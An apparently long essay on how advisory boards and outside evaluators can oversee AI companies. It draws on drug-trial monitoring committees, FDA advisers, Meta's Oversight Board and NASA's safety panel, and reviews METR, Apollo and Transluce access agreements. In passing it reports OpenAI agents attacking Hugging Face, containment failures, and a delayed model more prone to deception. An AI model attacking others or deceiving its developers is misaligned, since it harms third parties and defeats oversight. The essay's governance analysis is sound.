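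The stopping rule is meant to limit the extra risk of false results that comes with repeated reviews. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. A committee that applies the same test at five evenly spaced reviews will get at least one false result in about 14% of trials. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, keeps the total risk at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early reviews. To stop a trial at the first of five reviews, the difference between the groups must be so large that chance would produce it about once in 200,000 trials. By the last review, the threshold is once in 24. Committees often need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

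The sponsor still makes the final decision, but it would have trouble defending a refusal before the FDA, the ethics boards that approved the trial, or a court if more patients died.

### Three trials

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, would succeed its best-selling drug, Lipitor. It had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and enrolled 15,067 patients in the main trial. All took Lipitor, and half also took torcetrapib. At the end of November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive was still praising torcetrapib to investors. On 2 December, the monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 taking Lipitor alone. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 140 trials, which was less likely than the committee's limit of one in 100. Pfizer ended the trial the same day and abandoned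 the drug.

Advice rarely changes a decision this clearly. Pfizer had strong commercial reasons to continue, and it could not prepare an argument against the committee because it could not see the death counts by group.

The committee for VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, made the opposite choice and let the trial continue. The trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients, mainly to see which caused fewer stomach problems. By November 1999, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. A gap like that would appear by chance in only about one in 2,000 trials, so the warning was statistically stronger than the one about torcetrapib. The committee asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart data.

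The committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and a similar fall during the trial would have cost the couple almost $20,000. Nothing shows that this affected his judgment. The committee also had a scientific reason to hesitate, because without a placebo group it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. But the trial had no stopping rule for heart problems, so members had already seen the numbers when they had to decide how many were too many. A rule agreed in advance would have made it harder for a shareholder's interests to influence the decision.

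Under its plan for the heart analysis, Merck stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx occurred in that month, so the trial's main publication, in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen instead of 20 and 4. The committee had seen the warning signs early but didn't control what Merck told doctors.

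In 2021 another committee did challenge a sponsor's public claim. On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial of more than 32,000 people. The figure came from 141 cases up to mid-February, but the monitoring committee had seen later ones. That day the committee wrote to the company and US health officials, complaining that AstraZeneca had used outdated and potentially misleading data. The committee put the vaccine's effectiveness at between 69% and 74%. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the committee's concern public within hours. On 25 March AstraZeneca published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

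The difference turned out to be small, and the vaccine clearly worked. AstraZeneca said it had planned the earlier cut-off date. Still, nobody who had seen only the press release could have raised the objection. This committee was also unusual because the government institute had convened it, so its members had somewhere to take their complaint.

### Why the sponsor's money does less damage here

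A company that pays a data monitoring committee has less opportunity to use the money as pressure. While the results are secret, the company doesn't know whether to want the trial stopped or continued. The members have usually agreed on a stopping rule before they know which side it will favour. If they ignore a danger, regulators are likely to find it later when they examine the full data.

Sponsors also have a reason to keep the committee independent. The FDA may distrust a trial if the people running it saw the results early, so a committee that gives in to the sponsor could put the company's approval at risk. Few AI companies face a regulator that would reject a model because the company's advisers lacked independence.

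Members still face some pressure to keep a trial going, because they lose the fees for any later meetings if they stop it. A sponsor could fix this by paying for every planned meeting even if the trial stops early. People remember these three trials for their dramatic outcomes, so these cases can't show how often committees miss a problem without anyone noticing.

AI companies could copy the charter, the independent analyst and the closed session, but they can't keep the results secret from their own engineers, who test a model throughout its development and usually know the results first. An outsider who wants to check those results needs access inside the company.

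### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could see that material and report their conclusions.

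EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' resident examiners at the largest banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

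METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

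METR had already begun a separate study at Anthropic under looser rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

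For that study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of an ordinary summary, readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows.

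The October terms should produce fuller reports if Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly. The category for details of how it builds its models could cover much of the information METR would need to explain why a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated the evaluators' findings and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it allowed several to appear. But an evaluator whose report OpenAI blocked might not have been free to explain why.

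In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four evaluators.

Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI promised Apollo access in the first stage to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

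A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but Apollo can't find a record of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It's fair for OpenAI to want some check, because an employee may be mistaken or an evaluator may misunderstand, but this rule lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself.

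Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the project's terms in unusual detail. The six-week project, starting in early December 2026, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce staff will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team.

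Transluce can ask for more access during the project. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any company could easily give its advisory board the same right to request access and publish refusals, and the company would still decide what to share.

METR and OpenAI plan two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The second will test a monitoring system, though the agreement on it was still preliminary in late November.

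Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. It will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders can't rely on it as a check in the way they can rely on a report written for the public.

### The open letter and the promise of employee-like access

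On 18 September, after Altman's promise but before these agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders. The table compares what they asked for with three of the agreements.

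| | Open letter | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models undermine control | Internal tests of model behaviour |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one talks | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | No right to interviews in the published terms |
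| Internal systems and messages | The same as senior risk staff | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected records, but no internal messages | Selected tests and transcripts, but no internal messages |
| Models | The same as senior risk staff | Through the same internal tools | Selected public and unreleased models | A handful, at least one internal-only |
| Redaction | Only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
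| Editorial control | Evaluator | METR, with no company veto | Apollo publishes two reports, subject to redaction | Transluce, subject to redaction |

Critics said OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

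Von Arx argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can request a document only if they suspect it exists. An engineer can tell them about a test that nobody wrote up, or about an argument over whether to delay a release. But she may keep quiet if her managers will know she got in touch. The open letter asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but its conditions don't mention employees who speak to them.

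Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The missing standards are a problem, as Anthropic had said in September when it hired Accenture, but they don't explain the gap between OpenAI's promise and its agreements. "Employee-like" has a fairly plain meaning, and Transluce warned that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion, though he welcomed the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

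OpenAI still gave up a lot of control compared with 2025. Its evaluators can describe the terms they work under, and Apollo and Transluce can say when redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

The limits could still leave the main questions open. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. An inconclusive report would be honest, but a company could present it as an outside review that found nothing wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

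### Access to models before release, and after an incident

NPR linked Altman's promise to an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the usual outside tests could not have caught the problem, because evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and this problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

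This makes OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models serious. If Transluce finds that such a model is deceptive, it can't publish the result, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get its unredacted report. Transluce can also bring that committee any disputes about access. The people who can stop a release will therefore know more than the public. But if the committee does nothing, outsiders may never learn that it was warned.

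An inquiry after an incident needs its own terms. METR's *Updates* lists a July 2026 proposal on what outside investigators should ask after an AI system misbehaves, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. These terms are easier to agree on before an incident. Afterwards, the company knows roughly where the embarrassing records are, and it can limit the inquiry to other systems or give investigators too little time to reach them. A contract signed beforehand could set a minimum length for the inquiry and let investigators follow the evidence into related systems.

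### Who may look behind the redactions

On 27 November 2026 a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted version of METR's study of the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, which she called "a trade-off".

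The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but said it could still show the material to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is useful for advisory boards because a secret that would help a competitor if published online does much less harm when shown to five people who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a parliamentary committee may be harder to hold to confidentiality than a company's own advisers. But an AI company that already shows its evidence to evaluators could give its advisory board their full report and let the members question the evaluators without managers in the room.

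Someone outside the company can also check whether each redaction is reasonable. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the original and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Time limits on confidentiality would also help. Under one of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. AI changes so quickly that much of what would help a competitor today will be of little use in two years, but the evidence could still show whether the evaluators and the board had judged the danger correctly.

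## What happens to the advice

Good evidence improves a board's advice, but the host still decides what to do with that advice. How easily the host can reject it depends on who hears it and whether anyone can demand a response. The table lists the possible rules for handling advice, from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What the host must do | What it costs the host to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Listen | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the advice |
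| Published advice | Let the public see the advice | Criticism, and ammunition for opponents |
| Duty to respond | Answer in public by a deadline, with reasons if it declines | The same, plus reasons that outsiders can check later |
| Power to delay | Wait until the board's conditions are met | Lost time and sales |
| Binding decision | Obey | A breach of contract or of the law |

When advice is private, board members can be blunt, and managers can change their minds without seeming to have lost an argument. But a company that is set on its plan can ignore the advice.

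A duty to respond makes advice harder to ignore. US law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, and to give reasons for any refusal. If the department refuses and a similar accident happens later, the public can read its reasons. The FDA has a weaker duty. Within 90 days of an advisory committee's recommendation, the official in charge must review it and tell the affected parties what the agency has decided, or why it hasn't decided yet. The agency must record the reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to reply publicly to the committee.

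A board with the power to delay a release can cost its host money. If an AI company expects a new model to earn $50 million a week, a six-week delay could cost it $300 million. That gives the company a strong reason to fix the problems the board raises, but also to appoint members who are unlikely to object. The more power a board has, the more the rules on appointment and dismissal matter. Binding decisions also make the board's mistakes harder to correct.

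### How often the FDA follows its committees

FDA advisory committees publish their advice but can't enforce it. Daval and colleagues found that the agency approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported between 2010 and 2021, and eventually approved 33% of those that a committee had opposed.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in roughly three-quarters of the cases where it went against their advice. Differences in follow-up time may explain part of the discrepancy. If the FDA turns down a drug that its advisers favored and approves it two years later, a study with a short follow-up records a strict decision, while one with a longer follow-up records agreement.

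An agency that never read the advice could produce a gap similar to the one between 97% and 33%, so the gap alone doesn't show influence. Suppose 100 drugs have strong evidence and 100 have weak evidence. A committee supports 90 of the strong drugs and 10 of the weak ones. The agency ignores the committee and approves every strong drug and 30% of the weak ones. It would then approve about 93% of the drugs the committee supported and 37% of the drugs it didn't.

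| | Committee supports | Committee opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong drugs | 90, all approved | 10, all approved |
| Weak drugs | 10, of which 3 approved | 90, of which 27 approved |
| Approval rate | 93% | 37% |

Influence is easier to see when the host announces its plan before hearing the advice. In August 2021 the White House said it would offer COVID-19 booster shots to all adults from late September, if the FDA agreed. On 17 September an FDA committee voted 16 to 2 against boosters of Pfizer's vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously backed them for people aged 65 and over or at high risk. Five days later the FDA authorised boosters for roughly those groups, along with people whose jobs exposed them to the virus.

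The committee probably changed that decision, although some FDA scientists also had doubts about boosters for everyone. The effect lasted about two months, until the FDA authorised boosters for all adults in November without asking the committee again.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known drug that the FDA approved against the advice of its advisory committee. The committee had voted on four questions in November 2020. It rejected the claim that the one successful trial was strong evidence on its own. When asked whether that trial could serve as the main evidence once they had considered everything else, ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. They were more favorable about the drug's biological effect, with five saying Biogen had strong evidence that it affected the disease process and six uncertain.

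On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit while it runs another trial. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

Three committee members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine. Knopman had worked on one of the trials and had recused himself from the meeting. Kesselheim, who later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

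The approval stood, but in July the FDA narrowed its recommendation to patients with early disease. That month its acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, also asked the health department's inspector general to investigate FDA staff's dealings with Biogen. The resignations added to the pressure for both steps, though many other doctors were also protesting.

Two House committees published their own inquiry in December 2022. They called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between FDA staff and Biogen in one year. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers, who would normally get a separate one from each. In January 2025 the inspector general reported concerns about how the FDA had used accelerated approval for three of 24 drugs, including aducanumab.

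By then the drug had failed commercially. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in April 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. Some large hospitals had already refused to give it to patients, and European regulators had declined to approve it. Biogen earned about $3 million from it in 2021 and stopped selling it in 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

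Medicare and the hospitals reached their own conclusions, so their decisions can't be credited to the committee alone. But both could read its votes and watch its debate. If the advice had been private, a hospital that refused the drug would have been contradicting the FDA without the public support of an expert panel. Publishing advice can therefore matter even when the host rejects it, if someone else also has a decision to make. People whom criminals target with an AI model can't refuse it the way a hospital can refuse an approved drug.

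The FDA's reasoning also looks better in hindsight than its procedure does. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, and an FDA committee backed it unanimously in 2023. The advisers on aducanumab were right that Biogen had not proved the drug worked, but the agency's view that removing amyloid could help patients was plausible.

### Meta's answers to its Oversight Board

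Meta has agreed to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts. It has also agreed to respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations within 60 days, but it may decline them.

In a Facebook video in January 2023, Cambodia's then prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta's Oversight Board ruled that June that Meta should remove the video, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta followed the ruling and removed the video, but rejected the recommendation to suspend the accounts. Hun Sen had meanwhile threatened to block Facebook in Cambodia, so Meta could have lost access to the whole country by suspending him.

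Meta has accepted, at least in part, more of its Oversight Board's recommendations than it has refused. When the board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a system that gave celebrities and politicians gentler moderation, Meta promised to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part. It declined five and was still studying one. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board had made since 2021.

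The board's staff make that count from what Meta publishes or shows them. Meta also publishes its own progress reports, which can differ from the board's count, for instance when Meta says it already does what the board wants but offers no proof. The board's count is more credible than Meta's, but both organizations look better when the figure is high, because the board needs to show that it matters and Meta wants credit for listening.

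In a percentage, explaining a rule more clearly also counts as much as changing how Meta treats heads of state. The percentage leaves out decisions the board had no chance to advise on. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech, without first asking the board for a formal opinion. The board complained in April that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

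Still, because Meta has to respond to the board, outsiders have a record of what the board asked for, what Meta promised and what it refused. No AI company's advisory board has produced a comparable one.

### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI's council on well-being gives its advice in private. OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, which describes the council's role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

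Some members had already advised OpenAI informally. They helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. This was useful but ordinary influence on a product the company had already decided to make.

News reports at the council's launch listed eight members. By June 2026 the announcement on OpenAI's website named six, without Sara Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist, and Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist. It still called the six "this initial group" and gave no date or reason for the two departures.

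Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, this "adult mode" also surprised his staff.

When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

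OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but said the feature was still coming. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

#### Why OpenAI stopped

The host told its advisers that it would ignore them and then did what they wanted, but their advice may not have been the reason, because several other things had changed or gone wrong by March.

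OpenAI's age checks had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that could have let 12 million of them through. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may be a different measure. It also reports that models trained on sexual material produced descriptions of illegal acts that engineers found hard to filter out.

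Employees asked what erotica had to do with the company's mission. Some investors thought the feature risked OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In the same week it closed Sora, its video generator, which suggests that it was cutting back on consumer products anyway.

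The leak of the council's objections probably doesn't explain the first decision in March, to postpone the feature. The Decoder's account of the leaked advice already mentions the postponement, so the advice seems to have become public afterwards. The leak could have contributed to the indefinite halt later that month, because by then OpenAI would have had to launch the feature despite a public warning.

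One detail suggests that the advisers had some influence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. That reason is closer to the council's first objection, emotional dependency, than to investors' main complaint, the poor return for the risk. However, a company that dropped a product for commercial reasons might also prefer to give a more responsible-sounding explanation.

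The advice may have worked indirectly, by giving worried employees and investors an expert argument to repeat. Or OpenAI might have stopped when it did without any council. Only the company's internal records could show which is true, and even they might not, since managers don't always know which of several reasons persuaded them. If OpenAI had been required to respond, it would at least have given the council a dated, written answer in January, which outsiders could have compared with what it said in March.

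### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Unlike the council, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, can hold back a model. The committee began with much less independence. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a group that would make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as a member. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left the committee four months later.

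The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with the company, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board but isn't a member. The other three members at the time sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Because OpenAI made these promises to two state governments, it can't drop them as easily as a company can drop an advisory council.

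Kolter would not tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He answered the question six months later, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Its requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter said the company had never pushed back.

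Kolter's sworn testimony is better evidence of power than any AI company's advisory board can offer, but he didn't say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. A lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays the company can easily accept.

Not For Private Gain also points out that the members are part-time and that the committee has no publicly known staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". They also don't know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier containment failures before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent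 incidents by September. The committee's power to delay is little use against a danger that arises during internal testing if nobody tells the members about it.

#### Paul Christiano's terms

Paul Christiano brought technical knowledge to the committee when he joined it in September 2026. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment seems to meet a condition that gave OpenAI until late October to find a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain had complained that this condition was still unmet.

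Christiano also works as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, including competitors' models. The recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI but doesn't limit what he does on OpenAI's committee. It also means the government can't use one of its best-qualified people for the work he knows best.

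Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the committee, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He asked people to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't see the committee's decisions, so those decisions don't yet meet that standard.

#### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

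On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

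Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that no private company should make it alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it.

The committee may have played a part despite the silence. Its two earlier requests for delays became public only through a trial. It may have asked for this delay, or for test results that made the problem obvious. Jain's team may have expected the committee to object and acted first, or may have stopped the release without considering the committee. In each case the public would have seen the same announcement. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one sentence about each release, saying whether the committee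 approved it, delayed it or attached conditions.

The committee also needs employees who will tell it about problems. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives only their side of the dismissals, and in it they deny that they leaked information or knowingly broke the company's rules. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI named four evaluators the next month, but it had made the promise before the letter, so the timing is weak evidence that the committee acted on the letter.

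### Resignation as a sanction

Advisers who can't delay a decision can still resign. Axon paused its plan for armed drones after nine of its ethics advisers resigned, but the FDA did not reverse its approval of aducanumab after three of its advisers resigned.

The most complete resignation was that of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 after a fire killed three astronauts during a test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft. The panel could inspect and report, but NASA did not have to follow its recommendations.

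In 2001 NASA replaced five of the panel's nine members. Some of those replaced thought the agency wanted to get rid of critics, while NASA said it wanted newer expertise. In April 2002 the panel's departing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been as concerned about the safety of the space shuttle as he was then. He worried that NASA was putting off upgrades and repairs to save money. He did not think the next few flights were in particular danger, and he did not predict the accident that followed.

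The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing. That August the official investigation criticised NASA's whole system of safety oversight, and members of Congress questioned whether the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had been any use. On 23 September all nine members of the panel resigned.

The panel members resigned under criticism and said they wanted to let NASA start again; they were not mainly punishing the agency. NASA appointed a new panel within about two months. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to lawmakers as well as to NASA, which had been its only official audience. The resignations made this change easier, but seven deaths and a damning investigation would probably have led to some reform anyway.

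Resignation is an awkward way to protest because members can do it only once, and it removes the people who object. Suppose a nine-member board votes 5 to 4 against releasing a model. Two of the five resign in protest, and the company replaces them with people who favour the release. The next vote is 6 to 3 in favour. The resignations have given the company a favourable majority, which it could not have got by dismissing the two members without causing a scandal.

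A threat to resign avoids this problem if the company believes it. Five members who say in advance that they will all leave if the company launches without an agreed safeguard put more pressure on it than two who leave afterwards. Members also have to be free to say why they are leaving. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two people missing from its council's list left over adult mode, over something else or because their terms had ended, and a departure without a stated reason puts no pressure on a company. If a confidentiality agreement would stop a member from giving her reason, she may do more good by staying and putting her dissent on the record.

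## Design criteria for AI companies

An AI company can spare advisers the choice between resigning and staying quiet by writing better ways to object into the board's charter. The table lists ten proposed rules, worded precisely enough to copy.

The evidence is graded twice, once for whether a problem exists and once for whether a particular rule solves it, because the first is easier to show. "Statistical" means that researchers compared many votes or decisions, and "repeated cases" means that similar things happened to several boards.

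| Rule for the charter | Evidence of the problem | Evidence that the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside nomination.** Three named organisations that take no money from the company nominate all candidates and choose the first board. The board fills later vacancies from their lists. | Repeated cases | Nobody has measured it |
| **Fixed terms.** Members serve one four-year term. Two-thirds of the other members may remove someone for misconduct or repeated absence, but never for advice. | Repeated cases | Nobody has measured it |
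| **Prepaid funding.** The company puts five years' budget into a trust before the first meeting and adds another year's budget annually. It can't restrict what the board studies. | Repeated cases | One case |
| **Barred ties.** Nobody votes who holds shares in the company, works or consults for it, or is discussing a job with it. Former employees and consultants hold at most a quarter of the votes. | Statistical | Statistical, with mixed results |
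| **Cooling-off.** The company won't hire or pay members for two years after they leave the board. | Statistical, from patent examiners | Nobody has measured it |
| **Triggers and notice.** The company gives 30 days' notice before it first uses a much more capable model internally, releases one, removes a safeguard, or reverses a change it made on the board's advice. The board settles doubtful cases and may raise its own questions. | Repeated cases | One case |
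| **Independent voting.** Members write down an answer before the discussion and vote simultaneously after it. | Statistical | Statistical, but weak |
| **Raw evidence and staff.** The board and its staff see the same test results and incident records as the company's own safety team, and may interview any employee in private. | Repeated cases | Repeated cases |
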